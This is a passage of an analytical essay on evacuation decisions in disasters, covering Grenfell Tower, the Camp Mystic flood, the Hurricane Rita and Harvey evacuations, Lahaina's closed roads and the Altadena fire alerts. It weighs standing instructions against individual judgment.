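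The inquiry called the policy an "article of faith" within the brigade, so powerful that departing from it was practically unthinkable, though not everybody treated it that way. At around 01:40 a firefighter was using a loudhailer to tell residents to leave, though it isn't clear on whose orders, and at about 02:00 Daniel Egan, a station manager, said that the stay-put advice should be dropped. O'Loughlin never discussed it with Egan. He spent most of his 48 minutes in charge inside the command unit, setting up a command structure that followed brigade policy but did not give him information about what was happening in the tower.

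Andrew Roe, an assistant commissioner, took over at 02:44 and withdrew the stay-put advice three minutes later. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54* notes that smoke had filled the staircase and landings by then, and that many of the people still inside had lost their chance to escape.

### Was evacuation possible?

The commanders have a serious defence. The building had no evacuation plan. The inquiry found that the brigade's electronic record for Grenfell gave the wrong number of floors, contained no floor plans and had an empty box under "tactical plan". The tower had one staircase and no alarm or loudspeakers that could reach everybody. Thirty firefighters were on the scene at 01:30, and nobody had told the brigade that the cladding could burn. Lane thought it unreasonable to expect a fire service to make up fully for the faults of such a building.

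Dany Cotton, who led the brigade, raised the practical objection when she asked, "how do you get them all out?" The Fire Brigades Union's reply to the inquiry, FBU (2020), also has a chapter on whether mass evacuation was possible that night.

In response, the inquiry listed measures that could have been improvised. Operators could have told callers to leave and phoned earlier callers back, although the brigade's custom was never to do so. Police and firefighters could have tried loudhailers, the entry intercoms and the helicopter's loudspeaker. By 01:50 there were 91 firefighters available to enter the tower, and Dowden could have sent crews up to knock on doors and help people down. One officer at the scene had once emptied a six-storey building at night in much the same way.

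Moore-Bick admitted that none of these methods was reliable. He also doubted that there were enough firefighters by 01:30 to help everybody out safely. Only ten of those at the scene by 01:50 had the longer-lasting breathing apparatus suited to work high in the building, and no one had given the brigade a list of residents who could not manage the stairs. He thought prompt evacuation would probably have saved many more lives, but he gave no number and reached his judgment without expert evidence on how the brigade had performed.

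The defence is much stronger for the failure to run an escorted evacuation than for the failure to withdraw the advice to stay put. An escorted evacuation needed crews, breathing apparatus and a way to find people who needed help. At 01:30 conditions on the stairs were good, but few crews were available. More had arrived by 01:50, when the stairs were about to get worse. Withdrawing the advice needed only a message to the control room. Operators could have told only the residents who rang or whom they could ring back, and some of them might have died in the smoke as they left. But these residents had already noticed they were in danger, and most of them could still have walked out at 01:30.

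### What has changed

The inquiry recommended national guidelines for evacuating high-rise blocks and evacuation training for fire services. It also recommended that owners draw up evacuation plans, including individual plans for residents who would struggle to get out alone, and install a system firefighters could use to signal an evacuation to all or part of a building.

The plans became a legal duty in England on 6 April 2026, when *The Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025* came into force. The regulations apply to residential buildings with two or more homes that meet certain criteria. *Residential PEEPs*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, lists a height of at least 18 metres as one of them. Owners and managers must plan for the evacuation of residents who may have difficulty leaving by themselves. They must also have an emergency evacuation plan for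 the whole building, according to Northamptonshire Fire and Rescue Service's guide to the regulations. The London Fire Brigade has set up secure systems to receive residents' details.

With these details, a commander in Dowden's position would know which flats to send crews to first. The information will have gaps, because the duty to plan for a resident applies only if she has given explicit consent, according to Lincolnshire County Council. A plan also doesn't guarantee that there will be firefighters to carry her down. Staying put remains the normal advice in blocks designed for it, so a commander must still decide when the design has failed. To do that, he needs the operators' count of callers and their locations while the stairs are still clear.

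## Camp Mystic and the Guadalupe River flood, 2025

Camp Mystic was a Christian summer camp for girls on the Guadalupe River near Hunt, Texas. Before dawn on 4 July 2025, a flash flood there killed 25 campers, two teenage counsellors and the camp's director, Dick Eastland. Flooding killed more than 100 other people across central Texas that night.

As at Grenfell, people were under a standing instruction to stay where they were, and nobody withdrew it in time. But at Camp Mystic the counsellors left to decide for themselves were mostly teenagers or barely older, and the two or three in each cabin had a dozen or more children to look after. The fullest account is the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), which draws on more than 150 interviews.

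### The instruction and the inspection

The younger girls slept in thirteen cabins on low ground called the Flats. Older girls slept on Senior Hill, which floods often cut off from the rest of the camp. Every building displayed the same page of emergency instructions. In a flood, girls on Senior Hill were to stay in their cabins, and staff would bring them food by boat or truck. Girls on the Flats were also to stay in theirs unless the office gave them different orders. According to the instructions, all the cabins stood on "high, safe locations".

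This advice was sensible for the hill. Even shallow moving water can knock a person over, and in 1987 ten young people from another camp in the region drowned when a flood caught them during an evacuation by bus. Former campers remembered floods on Senior Hill as a treat because their meals came by boat, according to Texas Public Radio's *Investigators detail lack of training, 'complacency' at Camp Mystic* (2026). Eastland knew the Flats were different, since he had moved girls out of cabins there during earlier floods.

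On 2 July, two days before the flood, a state inspector recorded that the camp met the rules on emergency plans. Inspectors were sanitation specialists who checked that a written plan existed, and the health department did not judge its substance. Vertuno (2026) therefore overstates the inspection in *Camp Mystic relied on teen counselors with no emergency training before flood* by writing that the inspector "approved" the plan. State rules required a procedure for evacuating each occupied building. The camp had none for floods, so the committees concluded that the inspection record was wrong. Several families have sued state officials, and one lawsuit alleges that the department knowingly licensed the camp even though it lacked the required plan, according to CBS News' *Texas Rangers join Camp Mystic flood investigation amid neglect allegations*.

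### From the warning to the order

At 1:14 a.m. the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning that named Hunt and described the danger as life-threatening. Such a warning means people in flood-prone places should move to high ground immediately. Eastland was awake, checking the radar and his own rain gauge. At 1:45 he radioed his son Edward, a co-director, to say that two inches of rain had fallen in an hour and that the grounds crew needed to move equipment away from the river. The crew had finished by 2:14, but nobody had moved any of the girls.

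At about 2:20 a girl in Look Inn, one of the two cabins nearest the river, stepped out of bed into water. Her counsellors had no radio, and the camp did not allow them phones in the cabin. One counsellor from Look Inn and another from neighbouring Bug House disobeyed the instruction and ran through the storm to the office. The Eastlands drove back with them, decided the water was running off the hill behind the cabins, and told the counsellors to soak it up with towels.

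The counsellors had escalated the problem and received an answer in little more than ten minutes. The Eastlands may well have been right about where the water came from. At about 3:00 the river gauge at Hunt still read about ten feet. The river then rose to a record 37.5 feet by 5:10, an average of about 2.5 inches a minute, so looking at it at 2:40 was a poor way to predict its level an hour later.

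Eastland was the central authority for the girls in the cabins, but he was the man on the spot relative to the weather service, which had better information. He gave too much weight to what he could see. Others along the river made the same mistake. Lorena Guillen, who owned a riverside RV park, drove down to look at the water and saw nothing unusual. She called the sheriff's department at 2:08, heard that it had no information, and went to bed, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima. An hour later the water had risen ten feet, and the flood carried away all 33 vehicles.

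It is hard to act on warnings that usually come to nothing. The regional weather office gave every flash flood warning one of its two higher threat labels, so that phones would receive it, which made the label less useful for recognising an exceptional flood. But such warnings had become rare at Camp Mystic. Only two had applied to it during the summer season between October 2007 and the start of July 2025. A rule to evacuate at every warning would have cost the girls at most a couple of nights' sleep in more than 17 summers. (Warnings had been much more frequent before that, on 21 summer days between 2002 and 2007.)

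Just before 3:00 the guard at the front gate radioed that water was coming into her house. Eastland then gave the order to start getting girls out of Bug House.

### What happened to each cabin

Eastland, Edward and the night watchman, Glenn Juenke, fetched the girls in three vehicles, starting with the cabins closest to the river. They were headed for Rec Hall, a large wooden building with an indoor balcony.

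| Cabins on the Flats | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bug House, Look Inn, Hang Out | Left for Rec Hall soon after 3:00, in vehicles or on foot | None |
| Tumble Inn I and II | Left on the vehicles' second trip | None |
| Jumble House | Counsellors asked what to do, and the girls then walked to Rec Hall | One girl |
| Giggle Box | Left with Juenke's help and later climbed the hill | None |
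| Nut Hut, Chatterbox | Waited, then escaped through windows to the hill | None |
| Wiggle Inn | Stayed inside with Juenke, floating on mattresses | None |
| Bubble Inn | Waited until Eastland came at about 3:40 and apparently loaded everyone into his car, which the river swept away | All 13 girls, both counsellors and Eastland |
| Twins I and II | Waited until the water neared the ceiling; the current took nearly everyone | 11 girls |

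The counsellors in Nut Hut and Chatterbox at first followed the instruction. One in Nut Hut recalled that Juenke told them to "hang tight" and said someone would come back for them. When the water pinned their door shut, a counsellor broke a window screen with a rock, and they passed the girls out towards the hillside. At Chatterbox, one counsellor stood in the rushing water between the cabin and the hill and handed fifteen girls, one by one, to another counsellor on the slope.

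Some people in Bubble Inn and Twins might still have died if their counsellors had done the same, because those cabins were across the road from the hill, whereas Nut Hut and Chatterbox stood at its foot. The Twins counsellors eventually pushed girls out through a door and a window, but by then there was only fast water outside. Waiting worked in Wiggle Inn because its vaulted ceiling left room to breathe.

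Everyone in Giggle Box, which was on the same side of the road as Twins, escaped because they crossed while it was still possible. To get their girls out on foot, the Bubble Inn and Twins counsellors would probably have had to leave by about 3:30, perhaps before any water had entered their cabins. They would have had much weaker evidence for disobeying than the counsellors who used the windows. The Texas Tribune reported that one counsellor says she was told to stay even after that time. In a signed statement that the families' lawyers presented in court, she wrote that Edward Eastland reached her cabin in knee-deep water and said it was too late to leave.

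Leaving without a rehearsed plan was also dangerous. The Jumble House counsellors stayed behind to check that their cabin was empty, and their girls walked on without them. One ten-year-old turned back to fetch something and drowned.

### Was there enough time?

The committees found that everybody could have walked to safety at 3:00, when about an inch of water covered the road. They thought this was still possible during the second trip, when the water was ankle-deep. A photograph taken at 3:23 shows girls walking through the rain towards Rec Hall. Nobody used the office loudspeaker system to tell people in the cabins to leave, although it had played the bedtime bugle call a few hours earlier and there is no sign that it had stopped working.

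Three men collected the girls in vehicles, a few cabins at a time. Making some people wait can save lives in a crowded stairwell, but these girls could all have walked at once. Using vehicles created a queue, with the youngest children at the end. At least 39 adults besides the cabin counsellors were on that side of the creek, but most took no part in the evacuation, and some slept through the flood.

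Juenke gave a different view in April 2026, when he testified for the camp's operators. According to Newsday (2026), he told the court he had said at dawn that the camp could have had "a million different evacuation plans" and none would have worked. He also acknowledged that a general evacuation order early in the storm could have saved lives. His first statement is plausible for conditions after about 3:30, when he was wading between cabins in water that soon reached his waist, but much less so for 3:00, when the road was still passable.

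Edward Eastland defended the earlier delay, testifying that evacuating at about 2:00 would have been unreasonable because the river was still within its banks and there was lightning. He accepted that quicker decisions would have saved lives. The lightning was a real danger, but the staff could have avoided most of it by moving the girls the evening before, when a flood watch was already in force. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Casey Garrett, one of the legislature's two investigators, suggested that they could have held a slumber party on safer ground.

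Juenke's scepticism is more persuasive about where the girls should have gone. The water in Rec Hall rose to within inches of the balcony, where more than 100 girls and counsellors had crowded. The building swayed, and the counsellors feared the floor would give way. Sending seven more cabins of girls there might have caused a collapse. It would have been better to send many of them up the hill, as an earlier director did when the river flooded in 1932.

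### Mo-Ranch

The staff at Mo-Ranch, a Presbyterian conference centre and summer camp seven miles away, acted on what they saw. A worker who lived near the river noticed it rising, and some time between 2:30 and 4:00 staff moved about 70 children and their chaperones to higher ground. Tim Huchton, the chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that they did it to keep everyone safe.

At Camp Mystic, Eastland had been watching the weather for hours, and two counsellors had told him about water in their cabins. But he seems to have wanted proof that the river threatened the cabins before he moved anyone. The Mo-Ranch staff treated a rising river as reason enough to move people, and they did not wait for the county, whose emergency coordinator was ill and asleep.

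The comparison has limits. Mo-Ranch had to move a much smaller group than the 386 girls at Camp Mystic's riverside site, and it had adult chaperones to help. Its staff may also have had more time to respond to the rising river.

### Training and authority

Counsellors told Garrett they had feared getting into trouble if they took girls out into the storm without orders. The committees describe a camp culture that valued obedience over individual judgment. Eastland's staff called him "The General", and his son testified that any detailed flood plan existed only in his father's head, as Vertuno reports.

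During training, the counsellors had read the flood instruction aloud together, but they had no drills. Some remembered being told not to worry because it was "never going to happen". Bubble Inn and each half of Twins had only two counsellors, all in their first year, although the camp had traditionally assigned at least three to a cabin.

The camp let counsellors act without the office's permission in other emergencies. The fire instruction, on the same page, was to empty the cabin immediately and take the girls to the flagpole, with one counsellor in front and two behind. Nobody rehearsed this either, but it gave counsellors a reason to leave, a destination and a job each. The flood instruction could have done the same, for instance by sending each cabin up the hill as soon as water covered the road.

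Without such preparation, even good information and equipment could go unused. Three senior counsellors slept in rooms attached to the office, near phones, radios and the loudspeaker system. At about 3:30 a man upriver rang the camp's main number and urged them to evacuate. They thought an evacuation was already under way and did not act on the warning.

Simply telling counsellors to use their judgment would therefore have been little help. An 18-year-old responsible for several eight-year-olds needs to know beforehand what should make her leave, where to go, and that nobody will punish her if the flood never comes. Only the camp's management could have settled those things.

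Investigators are still examining whether the management's failures were criminal. In an affidavit supporting search warrants, a Texas Ranger alleged that the camp "consciously disregarded" a substantial risk of death. Prosecutors had brought no charges as of September 2026, when CBS News published *Texas investigators seek evidence of manslaughter, negligent homicide in 27 flood deaths*. The camp did not open that summer and has filed for bankruptcy reorganisation.

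### The camp-safety laws

Texas passed two camp-safety laws within about two months of the flood. Camps must now update their emergency plans every year, submit them to the health department for approval, train all staff and volunteers, and, at the start of each session, tell campers what to do in an emergency. They must also have a radio that receives weather alerts and a loudspeaker system that works without the internet. With narrow exceptions, the state may no longer license a camp that has cabins in a floodplain.

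New staffing rules require one counsellor for every six campers aged six to eight, so a cabin of 13 eight-year-olds needs three. The old rule required only one adult for every 25 campers overnight.

Flood-prone camps must also start evacuating as soon as the weather service issues a flash flood warning, according to The Texas Tribune. This rule replaces a director's judgment about the river with a standing instruction to leave. Some warnings will be false alarms, but judging by the figures since 2007, these should be rare enough to tolerate.

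Legislators said in June 2026 that they had dealt with every deficiency the investigators found except the counsellors' lack of any way to reach the camp's owners during the flood. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that they promised to fix this in the session beginning in January 2027. Radios would have helped the cabins that were still waiting at 3:30. But the two counsellors who ran to the office an hour earlier did reach the owners, who sent them back to their cabins. The committees' list of reforms does not include an explicit right for counsellors to evacuate without permission, although a camp could write one into its own plan.

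## Evacuation by road: Hurricane Rita, Lahaina and Los Angeles

Texas's new rule that flood-prone camps must start evacuating at the first flash flood warning suits a camp, because a few hundred children can walk up a hill without getting in one another's way. But when a whole region leaves by road, households that make a sensible choice for themselves can trap the people in most danger in traffic behind them.

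### Why the order of departure matters

Suppose 60,000 cars must leave a stretch of coast before a hurricane, and the roads out carry 4,000 cars an hour. The last car gets away after 15 hours. If 30,000 cars from safe areas inland join them, that rises to 22.5 hours.

Now suppose the storm closes the roads after 16 hours. Without the inland cars, the coast has emptied with an hour to spare. With them, and with the two groups evenly mixed in the queue, more than 17,000 coastal cars are still on the road when the storm arrives. Even mixing is an optimistic assumption, since inland drivers join the road closer to safety and so tend to be at the front. If all of them get ahead of the coastal cars, 26,000 coastal cars are caught.

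The usual remedy is phased departure, in which planners divide the region into zones and tell the most exposed zone to leave first, then the next. Phasing puts the people who least need to leave at the back of the queue, though it doesn't get the last of the 90,000 cars out any sooner. Authorities can also keep unneeded vehicles off the road, for instance by ordering driverless cars out of an area.

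Another measure is to reverse the inbound lanes so all traffic flows outward. In theory this doubles capacity, but police have to close every inbound ramp first, and cars bunch up where they cross to the other side and back. If the switch takes four hours and raises the flow to 6,000 cars an hour, the 60,000 coastal cars get out in a little over 11 hours instead of 15.

Both measures depend on central guidance. A driver on the coast road can't tell which cars ahead of her came from places that were never in danger. She can see that the inbound lanes are empty, but if she crosses into them by herself she may meet a fire engine coming the other way.

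### Hurricane Rita, 2005

In September 2005 Hurricane Rita, then the most intense tropical cyclone on record in the Gulf of Mexico, was heading for the Texas coast near Galveston. Hurricane Katrina had wrecked New Orleans a few weeks earlier, and Houston had taken in more than 200,000 evacuees. According to Baker's *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (2017), nearly 3.7 million people left the Texas coast, making this the largest emergency evacuation in American history.

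Many of them did not live in the areas most at risk. Half of Houston-area residents left, according to a poll reported in *Most Say They'd Evacuate Again* (Mack, 2005). Public Health Watch (2026) reports that even inland communities north of Houston began to leave, and that people from the most exposed places, such as Galveston, were stuck behind them. Planners call it a shadow evacuation when people outside the danger area also leave.

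Accounts differ on how much of a plan existed. Public Health Watch reports that local governments had no evacuation maps and had not set up zones. Risk and Resilience Hub's *Evacuation Planning In Texas Before and After Hurricane Rita* describes a staggered system in which residents of low-lying areas were to leave first. It says the system broke down when frightened people on higher ground left before many of those residents. The two accounts are compatible if officials had an order of departure in mind but residents could not look up their own place in it.

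The lanes towards the coast stayed almost empty until Governor Rick Perry ordered all lanes of two interstate highways to carry traffic away from it. Cars ran out of fuel, and the National Guard trucks that came to refill them had nozzles that fitted jets, not cars. Maya Hart, who left Galveston with her family, was still driving in heavy traffic 24 hours later. She ended up near Lumberton, 90 miles away, after a night at the roadside. Rita then turned and missed Galveston.

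Baker attributes more than 100 of the at least 119 deaths from Hurricane Rita to the evacuation. Public Health Watch counts 107 evacuation deaths, against six Texans killed by the storm itself. Many evacuees died of heatstroke and dehydration. A fire on a bus carrying nursing home residents killed 23 of them, or 24 by Public Health Watch's count.

This doesn't show that people in Galveston should have stayed. On these figures, about one evacuee in 35,000 died. That risk was worth taking for a family in a beach house that a Category 5 hurricane was forecast to hit, even though the forecast turned out to be wrong. It probably wasn't worth taking for a family well inland, whose car also lengthened the journey for people leaving the coast. The risk was far higher than average for frail people who sat in the heat for a day.

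The inland families weren't disobeying orders. Hart remembered constant doomsday coverage on television, but Public Health Watch reports that the disaster agencies gave few directives, and people didn't know what conditions were like on the roads. An instruction to inland districts to stay home would have been as valuable as the order for the coast to leave, provided people believed it.

Afterwards the Houston-Galveston Area Council, a regional planning body, mapped evacuation zones and routes with its thirteen counties. Zones now follow ZIP codes, so people can find theirs from their address. When Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, more than 1.5 million people left, and their journeys averaged six to eight hours, compared with 18 to 24 during the Rita evacuation, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*. Better planning may have helped,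 but fewer than half as many people were on the road, which alone could explain much of the improvement. Officials in the region have not ordered an evacuation on Rita's scale since the maps were drawn.

### Houston decides against leaving, 2017

Houston's officials made the opposite decision when Hurricane Harvey approached in August 2017. Governor Greg Abbott urged people between Corpus Christi and Houston to consider leaving even if their local officials had not told them to. Mayor Sylvester Turner declined to order an evacuation. With Rita in mind, he argued that the Houston area's 6.5 million people could not safely take to the roads at short notice.

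Harvey flooded much of Houston and killed at least 68 people in Texas, about half of them in and around the city. That is fewer than died on the roads before Rita, but the comparison can't show that Turner was right, because nobody knows how many people an evacuation in 2017 would have killed or saved.

His case depends on the difference between flooding from the sea and flooding from rain. The sea floods the same low ground each time, so planners can draw evacuation zones years ahead. Harvey's main threat to Houston was rain, and forecasters could not predict days ahead which streets would flood. An evacuation order would have had to cover nearly everybody, and drivers caught on a flooded motorway are worse off than people upstairs at home. The argument is weaker for neighbourhoods inside the flood pools of the two big reservoirs west of the city, because engineers knew the water would collect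 there and officials could have moved those residents without evacuating all of Houston.

### People who stayed for Ike and Ian

Before Ike, the National Weather Service told people in some areas that they faced "certain death" if they stayed. The sea then rose 10 to 20 feet along parts of the coast, according to UCAR, a consortium of universities that study the atmosphere. Live Science's *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* reported that, as the water went down, rescuers were collecting thousands of residents who had ignored evacuation orders. One assessment cited by The Texas Tribune found 74 Ike-related deaths in Texas, only seven of them before the storm arrived. The total doesn't separate people who ignored evacuation orders from people who weren't under one.

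Hurricane Ian killed about 150 people in Florida in September 2022, and its storm surge drowned about 40 of them, mostly in Lee County. Rescuers brought out more than 2,000 people. Lee County had ordered its first evacuations only about a day before landfall, later than its neighbours. Some people who stayed had little time to decide, so the deaths are evidence of the danger of late guidance as well as of disobedience.

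People who stay for a hurricane rarely know more than the forecasters. The beach may look normal the day before landfall, and residents who wait until they can see the surge coming up the street have waited too long to drive out. There may also be few ways to leave. Galveston, for example, has only one main road to the mainland.

Residents who stay may still have reasons that a forecaster doesn't know. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* notes that in most regions 30% to 40% of residents in official evacuation zones don't leave. After Hurricane Ike, the researchers interviewed pairs of Galveston residents from the same neighbourhood, one who had left and one who had stayed. The two had faced similar danger, and the interviews suggested that people differ in how much risk they will accept. Money also matters. David Abramson, a disaster researcher at New York University, calculated in 2008 that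 a week away cost the average Gulf Coast resident $500. He told Public Health Watch that people often follow family and neighbours rather than the evacuation order.

A county can help address such reasons. Texas has a voluntary statewide register of residents who need help in a disaster, and Galveston County plans to take local people on the register by bus to a hub on the mainland, which would allow those without a car to follow an evacuation order.

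### The closed roads out of Lahaina

Lahaina, a town of about 13,000 on the Hawaiian island of Maui, burned on the afternoon of 8 August 2023, and the fire killed 102 people. The danger changed within minutes, and some drivers knew more about it than the people directing them.

*In deadly Maui fires, many had no warning and no way out*, by Boone, Hollingsworth and colleagues, reconstructs the day from interviews, videos and public records. A fallen power line set grass alight early that morning, and by 9:55 the fire department had declared the blaze fully contained. One resident said it flared up again at about 2 p.m. By 3:30 high winds had brought down more than 30 power poles in West Maui, some of them along the highway at the south end of town. At about the same time, the fire department closed the Lahaina Bypass because of the fire. The fallen poles and the bypass closure together cut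 off the only route south.

Each closure had a reasonable purpose. There was fire near the bypass, and a driver who crosses a live cable may die. But the people who put out the cones were thinking about these dangers, while the drivers were thinking about the fire behind them. Judging the closure properly required knowing about both.

Nate Baird and Courtney Stapleton learned of the fire at 3:40, when their sons said they could smell s'mores. The family set out in a line of cars, turned south, and met cones and a crew working on the poles, who waved everyone back towards Lahaina. They drove round the cones and reached a neighbouring town by 4:18. Kim Cuevas-Reyes ignored instructions to turn right on Front Street, towards a shelter, and went left with her two children, passing the queue in the wrong lane. Another family left the jam and escaped on a dirt road in a four-wheel-drive vehicle.

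At 5:20 the county announced that the road south was clear. According to survivors, some people on Front Street had died by then, and others had jumped over the seawall into the ocean.

Two weeks later Maui's police chief, John Pelletier, denied that officers had ever stopped people from leaving. He said they had tried to keep drivers from going over live power lines, and that at some point they began directing people away from Front Street. His denial doesn't necessarily contradict the Bairds, who described a repair crew, not police. The denial also depends on what "stopped" means, since an officer may regard a closure as a warning about power lines, while a driver who doesn't know the reason will probably take it as an order.

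The lines also probably had no power. Hawaiian Electric, the power company, said later that month that its lines in West Maui had been without power for more than six hours when the afternoon fire began, though one resident thought the power in his area failed only after 3:20. If the company is right, someone knew that the main reason for keeping cars off the highway no longer applied, though poles and cables may still have blocked parts of it. The people at the cones most needed to know this, just as Dowden at Grenfell needed the control room's list of calls.

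It would have helped to tell drivers why the road was closed, for example "Power lines down, may be live." A driver with fire behind her could then have compared the two dangers, and one with no fire behind her could have turned round. Going round the cones could still have harmed other people. If the Bairds' car had snagged a cable and stopped across the road, it might have blocked everyone behind it.

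### What survivors' stories leave out

According to the headline of Boone and colleagues' article, those who dodged barricades survived. That is true of the people in the article, but it doesn't show that dodging barricades was safer, because anyone who drove round one and died could not be interviewed. Because of this survivorship bias, the interviews can't give the death rate for any of the choices people made.

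In an invented example, 1,000 drivers reach a barrier. A hundred drive around it, and ten of them die. The other 900 turn back, and 45 of them die. The next day, a reporter can find 90 people who drove around the barrier and lived, and all of them may say that disobeying saved them. But their risk of death was 10%, compared with 5% for the drivers who obeyed. If only one of the hundred had died, disobeying would have been safer, but the reporter would have heard the same stories, from 99 survivors instead of 90.

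A list of the dead has the opposite gap, because it leaves out the survivors. Associated Press' *Hawaii wildfire victims made it just blocks before becoming trapped by flames* (2024) describes the findings of the Fire Safety Research Institute, which investigated the Lahaina fire for Hawaii's attorney general. More than 60% of the victims had tried to flee. Judging whether fleeing was more dangerous than staying also requires knowing how many of the roughly 17,000 survivors fled.

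The number of victims who tried to flee can't show whether fleeing was safer than staying unless we also know how many survivors tried. Suppose 62 of the people who died had tried to flee and 40 had not. If 90% of everyone in the fire's path tried to flee, about 0.4% of them died, compared with 2.3% of those who didn't. If only half tried, the figures are 0.7% and 0.5%, and staying looks slightly safer. The 90% assumption is much closer to survivors' accounts of driving through smoke, running, or sheltering in the sea.

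Nearly 80% of the deaths were in the central part of town, where the fire spread fastest. Victims who had tried to leave were found an average of 800 feet from home. More than two dozen victims were on or near Kuhua Street, a narrow road that was the only way out for many people in a crowded neighbourhood. A car crash there trapped ten of these victims. Elsewhere, fallen poles, dead traffic signals and parked cars slowed traffic, and locked gates blocked some back roads.

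Most of the people who died while fleeing therefore probably never reached the cones at the south end of town. The closure may still have contributed to their deaths, since cars that turned back or could not get out lengthened the queues in the centre. The published findings give no figure for the deaths it caused, if any.

Following instructions did not protect everyone either. Claudette Heermance, 68, phoned the emergency number, and a dispatcher told her to evacuate. She left her housing complex on a motorised scooter, which ran out of power as the flames approached, and she died of her burns seven months later. Six residents of another complex for older people stayed in their flats and died there. Their average age was 86, and some of them may have had no safe choice by then.

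The investigators found no evidence that officials had prepared for the fire, despite days of warnings about dangerous weather. Someone with keys or bolt cutters might have opened the gates to give people another way out. Police knocked down a fence to help some people escape.

### West Altadena, January 2025

Inland Texans left before Rita without being told to, whereas people in west Altadena needed to leave but were told late. Altadena is a community in the foothills north of Pasadena, California. The Eaton fire spread into it from the San Gabriel Mountains on the night of 7 January 2025. Evacuation planners had used Lake Avenue, which runs north to south, as a boundary between zones. Areas east of it received orders on the first evening, but areas west of it received none until the middle of the night. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths were in west Altadena, according to the Los Angeles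 Times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts in the Eaton Canyon area |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all aircraft |
| 7:26 p.m. | First orders go out, including to Altadena east of Lake Avenue |
| 10:50 p.m. | Emergency callers report fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire chief reports a burning building west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | First burning building west of Lake Avenue that later damage records confirm |
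| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear on the radio that the fire is moving west |
| 2:33 a.m. | Police report a whole block on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders go out to west Altadena |
| By 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front has crossed Lake Avenue |

Two consulting firms have reviewed the delay for the county. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found a series of weaknesses rather than a single point of failure. These included unclear and contradictory policies on who could decide to evacuate an area. Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), by the firm Citygate, found "no failure" by the commanders and concluded that they could not reasonably have asked for the orders sooner. The county commissioned this second report at the request of the fire department whose decisions it examined.

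Citygate defends the commanders by arguing that, without aircraft, they could not see the fire in the canyons above them. At 12:56 a.m. the chief in charge of operations could see perhaps 50 to 75 yards through the smoke, and the main fire was on a ridge 1,200 feet above him. A National Guard programme was tracking the fire's heat by satellite, but its maps did not reach the commanders that night. The fire had spread mainly east at first, as an earlier fire in the same hills had in 1993, and the evacuation orders up to Lake Avenue seemed to leave a wide margin.

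The report also stresses that the orders went out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue. This is weak evidence that they were in time, because wind was carrying embers well ahead of the front. Citygate's own timeline shows an entire block west of the avenue burning 52 minutes before the order.

Citygate's account of the earlier reports is more persuasive, up to a point. It argues that fallen power lines probably started many of the fires before midnight, so scattered house fires in the west did not yet mean the main fire was coming. According to a summary published by Los Angeles County, McChrystal Group found that none of the addresses in the late-evening emergency calls appeared in the damage records. But by 1 a.m. deputies were already evacuating people west of the avenue, and in the next hour crews were dealing with about 30 separate building fires across the area. As at Grenfell,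 people handled the reports one address at a time. Citygate itself recommends assigning one specialist solely to study incoming information and advise the commanders whether their strategy is still working.

The reviews also dispute some interviewees' accounts. Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders should cover the foothills as far west as La Cañada. Headquarters staff did not remember this. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), as amended that May, says that text messages sent minutes after the call named only two zones, both to the east and both already under orders. Citygate reasons that somebody who had asked for more and been misunderstood would have followed up. The recollection is therefore doubtful, but someone may still have made the suggestion aloud.

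Critics do not accept the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026) contrasts it with the newspaper's reporting of spot fires and heavy smoke in west Altadena well before any alert. A separate timeline by the Fire Safety Research Institute mentions the fire spreading to the west as early as 9:30 p.m., almost six hours before the order.

Commanders recognised the danger at 2:18 and knew that people should leave, but an order took another 67 minutes to reach the public. A chief and a county representative worked out which zones to include and passed them to the county's emergency operations centre at about 3:00. Staff there prepared the messages and sent them 25 minutes later.

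The commanders could also have issued an evacuation warning, which tells people to get ready without ordering them to go. The Los Angeles Times reports that west Altadena never received one. County policy at the time did not require warnings for zones next to those under an order, although commanders sometimes issued them. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken order, so issuing one requires less evidence.

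West Altadena shows the danger of phased evacuation when nobody updates the phases. Phased evacuation works only if people outside the ordered zones stay at home, so they must treat the absence of an order as a sign that they are safe. McChrystal Group found that the phrase "The fire is moving east" on social media encouraged the same conclusion. Residents who could see embers landing in the street had good reason to leave without waiting for an order, but those who were asleep or could not leave without help depended on one.

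### The alert that went to everyone

Two days later the county made the opposite mistake. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January it tried to warn people near the Kenneth fire, a new blaze in the west of the San Fernando Valley, but the message went to phones across the county, which has nearly ten million inhabitants. The message gave an evacuation warning for "your area" without naming the area or the fire (letter from Rep. Robert Garcia's office, 2025).

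County staff had marked the right area on the map. According to a congressional report described by Insurance Journal (2025), the coordinates were not saved when the message passed to the federal alert system. Genasys, which makes the software, thought a network disruption might have been the cause, but the fault could not be reproduced. Long Beach Post reported that the software did not warn the county that the area was missing. Genasys has since added safeguards.

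The alert went to everybody because it had no area attached. A system could refuse to send such a message, which would prevent this error but might delay an urgent warning while somebody looks for the fault. A better design would show the sender how many people will receive the message and ask for confirmation, because an official who expects to reach a few neighbourhoods will notice a figure of ten million.

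The county sent a correction within 20 minutes. The message had only told people to be ready. If it had ordered them to leave and even 5% had obeyed, half a million people would have set out while real fires were burning. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that some phones kept receiving old alerts for days afterwards, even when the federal system contained no active messages.

Clearer wording would have limited the harm. If the message had named Calabasas and West Hills, most people who received it could have seen that it was not meant for them and caught the centre's mistake.

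### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

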